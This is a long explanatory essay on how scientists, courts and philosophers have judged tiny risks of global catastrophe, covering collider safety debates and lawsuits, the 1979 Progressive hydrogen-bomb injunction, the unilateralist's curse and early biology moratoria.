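Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, settled the question in 1979. They calculated that for a bomb to make the oceans explode, the water would need about 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it has, and the bomb would need a yield of 20 million megatons. Trinity's yield was about 0.02 megatons.

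### Compton's three in a million

The best-known number in the story, three in a million, comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in *The American Weekly* in 1959. According to Nautilus, she reported that he had decided to let the project proceed only if the chance of vaporising the world was below that number, and that the scientists' estimate was lower. In Buck's account, Compton also thought accepting Nazi slavery was better than risking the end of humanity.

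About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945. If the risk had been at Compton's limit, the expected number of deaths would have been

3 × 10⁻⁶ × 2.3 × 10⁹ ≈ 7,000

The Second World War killed several times that number on an average day, so someone who thought the bomb would shorten the war by a day could defend taking the risk. But Germany had surrendered two months before the test, so the fear of a Nazi bomb, which had made the project seem urgent in 1942, no longer applied. The calculation also leaves out future generations, and most of the people it counts lived in countries that had no say in the project.

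Probably no one ever calculated the figure of three in a million. Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, found nothing in the 1946 report that could have produced it (*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, 2003). In 2000 he asked Bethe about it through a colleague. Bethe suggested that Compton had invented the number "off the top of his head" and thought it was far too large. Scientific American gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

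Kent nevertheless thinks that Compton probably said what Buck reported, since Compton apparently never tried to correct it. If so, although the estimate was baseless, a senior leader of the project believed that a risk of about three in a million was roughly the most he should accept on behalf of the human race. Kent could find no sign that the magazine's readers objected.

### Strangelets and black holes

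In 1999 newspapers and magazines began to ask whether Brookhaven's new Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) could destroy the Earth. A collider speeds up two beams of particles almost to the speed of light and smashes them together. Most of the concern was about strange matter. The nuclei of ordinary atoms contain two kinds of quark, called up and down, and strange matter would also contain a third. Some theorists had suggested that it might be more stable than ordinary matter. If the collider made a strangelet, a small lump of strange matter, and it had a negative charge, it would attract nuclei and convert them into more strange matter until it had consumed the planet.

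For this to happen, strange matter must be stable, negatively charged strangelets must be able to exist, and the collider must be able to make them. A strangelet must then survive being slowed down by the surrounding matter and fuse with nuclei. Kent notes that physicists generally found the theoretical arguments against the first three assumptions convincing.

Physicists also had an argument that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion years, often with more energy than any collider can provide. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should have turned into strange matter long ago. Stars should also be turning into it, and astronomers would notice.

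This cosmic-ray argument has gaps. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might pass harmlessly through the Moon, whereas two beams colliding head-on can leave their products almost at rest. Physicists closed this gap by calculating what would happen to strangelets that slowed down in space and ended up inside stars. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes another gap, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found after RHIC had been running for five years. Observers can only live on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival can't show whether planets are safe or the Earth has been very lucky. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this by considering when the Earth formed. If disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed quite late. They put the risk from colliders below 10⁻¹² a year.

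Some feared that CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a ring 27 kilometres around, could create black holes. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, traces how the case for its safety changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams showed that the LHC might do so if space has extra dimensions. A CERN group replied in 2003 that any such black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which nobody had observed. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory of Hawking radiation questioned it, and CERN commissioned new work.

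In a 2008 paper, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that black holes would evaporate, and that any that did not would still be harmless. In some scenarios, a black hole would take billions of years to become dangerous. In scenarios where it would grow quickly, cosmic rays would already have destroyed certain white dwarfs, which are dense stars, that astronomers can still see.

Johnson does not conclude that the LHC was dangerous. The changes in the argument could mean that physicists were defending a decision they had already made, but scientists should also drop doubtful arguments and look for better ones. John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on a safety report, told *Physics World* that there was no scientific motivation for such reviews and that they were a "foregone conclusion". He added that the community had a right to expect CERN to show that its arguments were valid.

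### How Brookhaven judged an acceptable risk

Kent left the physics aside and asked what level of risk the physicists had called safe. A team at CERN had used observations of exploding stars to calculate that the chance of a quick catastrophe during RHIC's ten-year life was below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million. With six billion people alive at the time, a risk of that size means

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120 expected deaths

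Kent doubted that any government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 members of the public. He argued that a risk-averse society should consider a small chance of killing everyone at least as bad as the certain death of the expected number of people.

Other statements by the physicists were mistaken. The CERN team wrote that its figure made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. But a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per decade, multiplied by 50 million decades, is 1, so the figure allowed for a high probability of destroying the Earth in that time. Brookhaven's review committee first wrote that some of its limits, including one of about one in 10,000, left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the committee withdrew these comments and published revised limits, the weakest of which was one in 100,000, or 60,000 expected deaths. Kent believed that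 the government had approved the experiments partly because of the original version, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek approval again.

These figures are upper limits on the risk, and the true risk may be zero. The revised report relied mainly on the theoretical case against strangelets, which Kent did not dispute. He objected that physicists had told the public that the limits alone were reassuring. In a note he added in 2015, he showed that the limits based on the Moon were weak evidence, because even if the risk had been as high as those limits, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving until now.

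He proposed a stricter standard, based on British rules for radioactive waste. These rules aimed to keep the chance of an event that might kill about five people below one in a million a year. Applying the same number of expected deaths to six billion people gives

10⁻⁶ × 5 ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ a year

Counting future generations would lower the limit to about 10⁻²². A rule of this kind treats extinction as an ordinary accident with more deaths.

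Some people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven considered an easier test that compared the collider with natural dangers. An asteroid large enough to cause human extinction may hit the Earth about once in a billion years, so an experiment less dangerous than that would add little to the existing risk. Kent replied that nobody would excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year on the grounds that many more die of natural causes.

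He took more seriously the objection that his calculations left out the benefits of research. Physics might lead to a discovery that saves a great many lives, and even a small chance of that could outweigh a one in 10¹⁵ chance of catastrophe. But then the physicists would have to argue that the experiment was worth the risk, and they had instead argued that the risk was negligible.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

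A very small probability is only as trustworthy as the argument behind it. Ord and colleagues express this in a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

A safety report provides only one of these quantities, P(X|A), which is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The last term accounts for the possibility that the report contains a serious mistake.

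Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in ten thousand. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷

or about one in ten million, which is a hundred times the reported figure. Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake. Making the calculation more precise would barely change the total, but checking the argument could change it a lot.

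Serious mistakes are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. One analysis of the strangelet danger took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one.

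Physicists have made such mistakes even when they knew that lives were at stake. In 1954 Los Alamos tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that it expected to yield between four and eight megatons. It yielded 15, because the designers had overlooked the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and one of the crew died. In a milder case, one of the LHC's own magnet units exploded during a test in 2007. The director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that built the unit, said that four engineering reviews had missed a simple balance of forces.

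The formula is harder to use than the example suggests because P(X|not A) is so uncertain. A slip in a safety report does not make the experiment dangerous, and a physicist might think the Earth would almost certainly survive even if every published argument were wrong. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument has only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%. They think it too bold to assume this without a further argument. Someone who considers each step towards a killer strangelet unlikely could reasonably disagree, but that would be a personal judgement that the safety report's calculation could not support.

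Using more than one argument can reduce the problem. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the risk from mistakes in the example above would fall from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹⁰. Giddings and Mangano gained some of this protection by arguing first that black holes evaporate and then that stable ones would be harmless. But the arguments must be independent. Kent points out that the astronomical evidence about strangelets also relies on theory, so a single error in the theory could undermine both the theoretical and the astronomical arguments.

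### The lawsuits against CERN

Opponents of the LHC asked several courts to stop it. In March 2008 Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, sued CERN and several American agencies in Hawaii. The plaintiffs had to find an American law that applied to a machine in Europe. They chose the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions.

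Judge Helen Gillmor of the US District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* in 2008. She ruled that the US contribution to the collider was not a "major Federal action", because the United States had paid $531 million, less than 10% of the cost, and had no vote in CERN's council. Gillmor wrote that the debate concerned "more than just the physicists", but that it belonged in the political process. By then CERN had sent the first beams around the ring.

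The Ninth Circuit rejected Wagner's appeal in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). A plaintiff in federal court must show a credible threat of harm that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. The judges held that Wagner had only a "speculative fear", and that an order against the American government would not affect CERN, which he had never properly served with the lawsuit.

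A German woman lost her case over the collider, first in Cologne and then in the higher administrative court of North Rhine-Westphalia. Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), refused to hear her complaint because she had not substantiated it. According to the news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), she had failed to give a coherent account of how the disaster would happen, and the court added that overwhelming scientific opinion saw no danger. *Der Weltuntergang juristisch* reported that opponents also complained to the European Court of Human Rights, but that court declined to delay the collider's start.

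None of these courts held a full hearing on whether the collider was safe. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, identifies jurisdiction as the main obstacle. CERN is an intergovernmental organisation with immunity from legal process in Switzerland and France, where the collider is located, so hardly any court could examine the danger beforehand.

CERN did have some public oversight. Its 20 member states each had a vote in its council, and the German parliament's research service reviewed the feared scenarios in 2008. But other countries had no vote, though their people would also have died if the fears had been right.

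Even a judge with jurisdiction would have struggled to decide the case. Nearly everyone who understood the physics had a connection with CERN, which claimed that half the world's particle physicists came to it for their research. All five members of its safety group worked in its theory division. Giddings did not work for CERN but was expecting a visiting position there. Johnson adds that the machine's safety depended partly on facts that experiments with it might reveal, such as the number of dimensions of space.

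CERN's public statements would not have helped a judge much. After the trouble Brookhaven's figures had caused, CERN avoided giving any probability of disaster. Its chief scientific officer, Jos Engelen, told the *New Yorker* that officials had instructions to say the probability was zero, not very small. The policy prevented critics from multiplying a small number by the world's population, but it also hid the possibility of a mistake.

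Johnson suggests that judges should look at how the experts reached their conclusion, since they cannot check the physics themselves. They could ask questions of a kind judges are used to, such as whether the reviewers' careers depended on the experiment, whether their community tolerated dissent, and how many debatable assumptions the argument required. The answers might give a court reason to distrust a review, but they can't establish that a black hole would destroy the Earth. A court that halted every experiment whose experts knew each other and whose safety case was complicated would stop a great deal of harmless research.

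The law gives judges no clear limit either. Johnson cites a 1946 case about a coal mine that might make the ground under a railway collapse, in which an American appeal court declared that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". A court that applied this literally to risks to all of humanity could stop almost anything.

### Tiny chances of vast losses

Philosophers call an extreme form of this problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed mugger promises to return tomorrow with an enormous reward if his victim hands over his wallet. The victim doesn't believe him, but however small a probability he gives the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make the expected value favourable. A critic of an experiment can likewise name a disaster so large that even a tiny chance of it outweighs the benefits. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people should take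 even small chances of a huge disaster seriously, but accepts as reasonable the objection that this seems to prohibit almost anything if the claimed disaster is large enough.

Häggström illustrates how badly calculations of expected deaths can mislead. He thinks crossing a street has a greater than 10⁻³⁰ chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. If 10⁵² future lives are at stake, Bostrom's highest estimate, then even a 10⁻³⁰ chance means 10²² expected deaths, but nobody should stay at home because of that. A one in a million chance of killing the eight billion people alive today gives 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström thinks this should carry very serious weight, though he is unwilling to say that the calculation alone settles the matter.

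Ord and colleagues reply that most actions have no plausible way of destroying the world. Dropping a pencil might conceivably do it, but not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to, so the two possibilities cancel out. The collider was different because physicists had published theories in which it could make black holes, and no comparable theory linked leaving it switched off to a disaster. The German court's demand for a coherent account similarly filters out fears without a mechanism. But an ingenious critic can invent a mechanism for nearly anything, so someone still has to judge how plausible it is.

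The simplest solution is to ignore all probabilities below some limit, but a limit that seems safe for one experiment may be reckless as a general policy, because small risks add up. If a million experiments each had an independent one in a million chance of ending the world, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63%.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, in work that Häggström cites, explore a deeper difficulty. Suppose someone swaps a certain benefit for a 99.9% chance of one a thousand times larger, then keeps swapping, each time multiplying the probability by 0.999 and the benefit by a thousand. Each swap looks sensible, but after about 20,700 of them the chance of receiving anything is one in a billion. People who accept every swap end up relying on that chance. People who stop somewhere must say that, at that point, no gain is large enough to justify a slightly lower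 chance of success. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. No known theory avoids all three results, so the fact that expected-value calculations give odd answers at the extremes does not prove that some other method is better.

Kent's answer was more practical. He thought it was too early to assume that strict limits would make life impossible, since regulators already work with risks of one in a million and careful research can often reduce them further. Brookhaven could have funded more theoretical work and begun with cautious experiments before running the collider at full power. This would have caused some delay and perhaps ruled out a few experiments. Kent wanted society to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposed a particular machine, after a debate that included experts with no stake in it. He doubted that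 people would ever agree on a single number, but thought even a range of carefully argued opinions would be better than leaving the choice to whichever scientists a laboratory consulted.

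## The hydrogen bomb article of 1979 and decisions to publish alone

In 1979 an American judge barred *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly magazine, from printing an article that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. He feared that it could help bring about a nuclear war. The ban ended after six months, when other people published the secret. Philosophers have since used the case to illustrate the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for harmful acts to happen too often when any one of several well-meaning actors can carry them out alone.

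### A secret from the moment of its creation

Howard Morland, a freelance writer on energy and nuclear weapons, wrote the article. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Twenty Years After* (1999), he pieced it together from interviews and unclassified publications, and the result was broad, conceptual and wrong in places. On February 27, 1979, the magazine sent a copy to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that much of the article was secret and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused and said it would publish unless a court intervened.

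Morland had not stolen any documents, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, whatever its source, unless the government has declassified it. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* explains that such information is "born secret", meaning that it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it. People who work out from library books how a weapon functions may not tell anyone else if they have reason to believe that this will injure the United States or help a foreign country.

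Judge Robert Warren of the US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin issued a temporary order against the magazine on March 9. Morland (1999) recalls in *The Holocaust Bomb* that Warren had not yet read the article and said he would think for a long time before giving the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda.

American courts rarely allow prior restraint, which means stopping a publication in advance instead of punishing the publisher afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Warren distinguished the hydrogen bomb case on three grounds. The Pentagon Papers described events at least three years old, the government had shown little danger in them beyond embarrassment, and no specific law had prohibited their disclosure, as one did in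 this case.

Warren was still reluctant to act. The Federation of American Scientists, which opposed publication, had urged him to give the two sides a last chance to settle. He offered them a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer, who would try to agree on what to cut. They did not accept, and on March 26 he issued an injunction. As far as he knew, it was the first of its kind in the country.

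### How the secret came out

In June the magazine asked Warren to lift the ban because the secret was already out. The government had mistakenly declassified two reports, at least one of which contained the secret, and both had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years. Warren refused in a second *United States v. Progressive, Inc* opinion (1979). He held that a clerical error did not make the reports legally public, and said he could not tell whether foreign agents had read them. Newspapers had printed guesses about the bomb since March, but he found these too vague to matter.

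Other people then made public what the magazine could not. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, explained the secret in a letter to another senator. The government obtained an order to stop Berkeley's student newspaper from printing Hansen's letter, but on September 16 the *Madison Press Connection* printed it in full. The Justice Department gave up the next day, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. Morland's article appeared unaltered in November, by which time the case had cost the magazine $150,000.

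The lawsuit had also created new secrets to protect. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, a press report from the time, said that government experts believed someone had leaked information from their own confidential court filings, and that officials seemed keener to find the leakers than to prosecute the newspaper.

The injunction failed because it bound only one magazine, and anyone else who worked out the secret could reveal it. It also gave people like Hansen a reason to try. Morland had expected something like this. He carried a 1970 report in which a Defense Department task force said classified information was unlikely to stay secure for five years.

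### Warren's argument from unequal errors

Warren admitted that he might be wrong whichever way he ruled, so he compared the two possible mistakes. If he wrongly silenced the magazine, he would damage a basic right, but people can overthrow a dictator, repeal a bad law or reverse a judge's error. If he wrongly let it publish, he "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which would also end freedom of the press. He called this the "disparity of risk" and ruled against the magazine because people could correct that mistake later.

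This is the same concern that makes existential risks seem different from ordinary ones. Warren was trying to preserve a society's ability to change course, and he was willing to restrict a freedom to do it. But his comparison considers only how bad each mistake would be, and a judge also needs to know how likely each one is. Let p be the probability that publication leads to annihilation, H the harm if it does, and S the harm of silencing a magazine that would have done no damage. Silencing it is the better choice when

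pH > (1 − p)S

Warren showed that H is far larger than S but never estimated p. If H is so large that p does not matter, the argument runs into the problem of Pascal's mugging again and would justify banning even ordinary physics textbooks, which also help people who want to build bombs.

Warren's findings about the article itself were modest. He thought it was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since making a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and a team of skilled scientists. It might let "a medium size nation" make one sooner. Annihilation would require much more than that. Some country without the weapon would have to be trying to build one, the article would have to save it time, the earlier bomb would have to cause a war that would not otherwise have happened, and the war would have to kill everyone. If each step had a one in ten chance, given the steps before it, the total would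 be one in 10,000. About 4.4 billion people were alive in 1979, so that would mean

10⁻⁴ × 4.4 × 10⁹ = 440,000 expected deaths

which is a strong reason to delay a magazine article. If each step had a one in a hundred chance, the figure would be 44. Both sets of numbers are invented, but the case for the ban depends on which is closer to the truth, and the court did not try to find out.

Warren found that publication would cause the direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country that the law required, because it would help other countries build the weapon faster. That harm is serious, but it falls short of the annihilation he feared, and governments would still have had time to respond with treaties, controls on nuclear materials or threats of retaliation.

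The argument also assumes that the ban will work. If a ban has only a one in ten chance of keeping the secret, it prevents at most a tenth of the expected harm, but the magazine still loses its freedom to publish. The chance of success was probably low, because the reports were on open shelves and the sources were in ordinary libraries. Warren could reply that delay has value too. He pointed out that Hitler's rockets came too late to affect the outcome of the Second World War.

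A court can accept the argument without approving every kind of censorship. Warren banned only the technical passages and left Morland free to attack nuclear policy and official secrecy. He also relied on sworn statements from experts, including Hans Bethe, who said the article described ideas missing from the public literature. A minister who cited annihilation to suppress criticism of a war could not meet those conditions. But judges would have to enforce them, which was hard even here because the magazine's experts contradicted the government's.

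The law has hardly developed since. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how American law might restrict dangerous AI. It notes that the rule on born secrets still stands, that Warren's decision does not bind other courts, and that the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. It finds no clear precedent for stopping a publication because of a speculative risk, even an existential one. Courts are more willing to accept licensing schemes if officials follow clear standards, decide quickly and must justify a refusal, and if judges can review their decisions.

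*The First Amendment and the End of the World* (Harris, 2007) proposes a law for information that could destroy a city, a continent or the planet. The law would cover only the most dangerous material, require a warrant before officials seized anything and give the owner a fast court hearing afterwards. It would apply even to information that is already public, which the events of September 1979 suggest would be very hard to enforce.

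### What Morland thought the public gained

Morland did not think he was gambling with other people's lives. He first wanted a diagram of the bomb for a slide show, with each part labelled with its manufacturer, so that audiences could see nuclear weapons as an industry. He came to believe that secrecy kept the public out of decisions about these weapons, because people who knew the secret could dismiss the opinions of people who did not. He and the editors also thought that only control of nuclear materials could stop the bomb from spreading. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, told the court that publication would show that the country's security lay in open debate.

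Warren replied that he could find no plausible reason why people needed the technical details for that debate. This is a good answer about the details, since a voter can oppose the arms race without knowing how a warhead works. Morland had a better point about secrecy itself, because a reporter who finds a supposedly vital secret in encyclopedias has shown that the government is relying on something that doesn't protect anyone. But the lawsuit had already publicized that point by the end of March, without the article.

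The disaster that officials had predicted did not happen after the article came out. Morland writes that decades later the world still had the same five acknowledged thermonuclear powers as in 1979. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who had told him that millions of people would suffer, changed his mind. Dyson wrote in 1984 that publication had taken the scientific glory out of bomb design, and he thought it was probably no coincidence that the nuclear club had stopped growing.

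This is weak evidence that publishing was safe. Even if the article had a 1% chance of leading to a nuclear war, there would most likely have been no such war. The number of countries with hydrogen bombs may also have grown. India said it tested one in 1998, though experts dispute this, and North Korea said it tested one in 2017. No public evidence shows that the article helped either country.

However, if Morland was right that secrecy made nuclear war more likely, Warren's argument loses its force. Blocking the article would then also risk annihilation, so a judge would have to compare two small and uncertain probabilities of it instead of weighing the loss of a right against the destruction of the world.

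### The unilateralist's curse

Warren asked what a judge should do about one magazine. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use the same case to ask what happens when many people could each release a secret. Several governments knew this one, and each had chosen to keep it. The magazine's staff thought that the benefits of disclosure outweighed the danger of helping countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa, and their view decided the outcome. When anyone who knows a secret can release it, the outcome depends on whoever most favours releasing it, however cautious the others are.

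Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse. If many people bid for an oil field and each makes an honest estimate of its value, the highest bidder has probably overestimated it.

The probability of a mistake is easy to derive. Suppose that N people can each carry out an act whose true value to the world is V. Nobody knows V, so each person forms an estimate, V + d, where d is a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If the act is harmful, V is negative, and a person does it by mistake when d is greater than −V. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no greater than x. Each person then correctly holds back with probability F(−V). If the errors are independent, all N people hold back with probability F(−V)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one of them acts is

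1 − F(−V)ᴺ

If a harmful act has V = −1 and errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1, then F(1) is about 0.84, so one person alone would make the mistake 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person makes it is 50% with four people who can act, 58% with five, and 97% with twenty. Nobody in the model is selfish or reckless, and their estimates are correct on average.

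The chance that someone acts falls quickly as the act becomes more harmful relative to the size of the errors. With twenty people, at least one acts 37% of the time if V is −2, and less than 3% of the time if V is −3. The curse is therefore strongest for acts that are harmful but not obviously so.

Real cases do not match the model exactly. Governments kept the hydrogen bomb secret partly for their own advantage, so the people involved did not share one aim, and Hansen was reacting to the lawsuit, so they did not judge independently. The case of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, is closer. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he told his colleagues, which started the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that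 he had overestimated the German threat. He acted for the common good, and he had correctly assumed that other physicists could release the same information.

### Three remedies

People who could each act alone might first share what they know and discuss it. This corrects errors that come from missing information, but they may not know who the others are. If the knowledge itself is dangerous, sharing it may cause the harm. Discussion doesn't always produce agreement either. After reading all the statements in the *Progressive* case, Warren concluded that wise and patriotic people could hold opposite views about it.

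A person can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. An experienced bidder offers less than his own estimate, because he knows that if he wins he was probably too optimistic. Similarly, someone thinking of releasing a secret can ask what it would mean if everyone else who knew it had decided to keep quiet. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious such a person should be if the values of possible acts also follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1. If only one person can act, they should do so whenever their estimate is above zero. If two people can act, each should do so only when their own estimate is above 0.54, and if four can, only when it is above 1. Four people who follow this rule carry out an act with V = −1 about 9% of the time instead of 50%, and still carry out one with V = +1 about 94% of the time. But few people could do this calculation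 for a real decision, and they would need to know roughly how many others could act.

The remaining remedy is to follow a group rule even while disagreeing with the group. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would avoid the curse, because only one person would decide. A law or a majority vote would be more acceptable. Where neither exists, people can imagine how a vote would go and act only if they expect a majority to agree. National laws may not be enough for risks that cross borders, because the country that views an act most favourably is the most likely to permit it.

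Someone must also decide who may vote. If only those able to act can vote, people who considered developing the technology and decided against it have no say, which tilts the result towards release. Three companies could vote two to one for something that almost everyone else opposes. Asking everyone affected would be fairer, but the public can't judge whether to release a secret without learning what it is.

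### When one actor can block a good act

The curse also works in reverse, when each member of a group can block an act. In Norse mythology, the god Baldr could leave the underworld only if everything in the world wept for him, and he had to stay because one giantess refused. On the United Nations Security Council, any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution that the other four support. If five well-meaning people can each veto a good act (V = +1), the chance that at least one of them wrongly blocks it is 58%, the same as the chance that at least one of five would carry out an equally harmful act.

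On the model's assumptions, five people would do this well under different rules:

| Rule | Chance that a harmful act (V = −1) goes ahead | Chance that a good act (V = +1) does not |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act alone | 58% | 0.01% |
| One chosen person decides | 16% | 16% |
| A majority must agree | 3% | 3% |
| The group acts on its average estimate | 1% | 1% |
| Everyone must agree | 0.01% | 58% |

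Requiring everyone's consent looks as bad as letting anyone act only if we assume that wrongly going ahead and wrongly holding back do equal harm. Warren argued that sometimes they do not. Suppose that harmful and good acts are equally common, that people misjudge them as often as in the table, and that wrongly going ahead does R times as much harm as wrongly holding back. Requiring unanimity is then better than a majority vote if R is more than about 18. For most new products, a wrong approval does far less than 18 times the harm of a wrong refusal. For a technology that could kill everyone, it might do more, which would be a reason to give many parties a veto over its release. But the good act might itself protect against some other catastrophe, and vetoing it could be just as deadly.

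### Rebels who were right

The main objection to the curse comes from history. Bostrom and colleagues admit that people who defied their contemporaries seem to have brought about much progress. In an earlier version of the argument, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) acknowledge that their principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church, and they call this embarrassing. Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers presents the same difficulty, because most of the officials who could have leaked them would presumably have voted against it.

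Their replies differ in what they imply for the future. Successful rebels may simply be better remembered than failed ones. Humanity may also have been lucky so far, in which case people should now be more cautious. Or the curse may have done good by offsetting an excessive respect for authority. If that respect is still as strong, removing the curse alone would make things worse. Another answer in Ellsberg's case is to count the votes of the American public as well as those of officials with access to the papers.

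The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, published on the forum LessWrong, argues that the pressure to conform is still strong. It says that people who act alone risk their jobs, their friends and sometimes their freedom, and that a general rule against acting alone would slow progress even further. Its examples of people who did good by acting alone include Harriet Tubman, who helped slaves escape, and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 treated a warning of American missiles as a false alarm. The essay accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, call for caution, but says that people who want to stop an act should point to the specific harm it would do.

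That is sound advice when someone can identify the harm. But the examples don't all support acting alone to release something dangerous. Petrov held back when the warning system indicated that an attack had begun. His case suggests that one person should be able to stop an irreversible act, which is compatible with requiring many people to agree before starting one. Tubman's opponents wanted to keep other people as property. The model is about well-meaning people who estimate the common good differently, so it doesn't describe her situation. A commenter on the essay makes a similar point about the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret.

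Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions often already deal with the problem. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should send it on for testing even if it shows signs of side effects, because later trials exist to catch dangerous drugs. Most new businesses fail, but society gains from letting their founders try. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme disasters, for new technologies and for areas with weak regulation, such as leaded petrol in the 1920s. If he is right, the curse is an argument for creating public oversight where there is none, and gives much less reason to restrain people whose mistakes an existing system will catch.

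### Whether the curse requires extinction

The formula doesn't require a risk of extinction. V could be the value of telling a sports coach about his surprise party, one of the examples Bostrom and colleagues give. The act doesn't strictly have to be irreversible either. If people can undo it, its opponents still waste effort on undoing it, and some of the damage may happen before anyone notices.

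The problem is much worse when an action can't be undone, because the most optimistic person then makes a permanent decision for everyone. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia so that he could hunt them. Many others could have done the same, and it took only one. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland, and no later public decision could remove them. Published knowledge can't be withdrawn either, as the government learned in 1979, and neither can AI models with open weights, whose internal numbers anyone can copy once a company has posted them.

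The rabbits were a disaster, but Australians survived to pass strict laws on importing animals. Nobody could do that after a mistake that killed everyone. The risk of extinction therefore strengthens the case for setting a group rule before anyone acts, though the same curse already justifies such rules for rabbits. It also affects how much people's estimates differ. A well-meaning person would never do something that was certain to kill everyone, but when an act may have a tiny chance of doing so, experts' estimates of that chance can differ by a factor of a thousand. When estimates vary that much, someone is likely to think the act is worth the risk.

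The curse is about how often a group makes mistakes, and it does not show that acting alone violates anyone's rights. A vote among five laboratories could reduce the rate of mistakes to 3% without asking any of the billions of people who would bear the risk.

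## Three halts to research in biology

Biologists have tried three times to keep any one laboratory from going ahead alone by calling a moratorium, an agreed or imposed halt that usually lasts until stated conditions are met. They stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and some with bird flu in 2012, and since 2024 many have agreed that nobody should build mirror-image bacteria. Scientists can stop their own work without anyone's permission, but it is less clear whether they may resume it on their own authority, because other people then share the danger.

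### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, forming recombinant DNA, and to have bacteria copy it. Some of them feared that a bacterium carrying foreign genes might escape and start an epidemic. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking researchers everywhere to put off two types of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards. One type might have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would have given them DNA from animal viruses. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, had already postponed an experiment of his own with a monkey virus. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, two inventors of the technique, also signed the letter.

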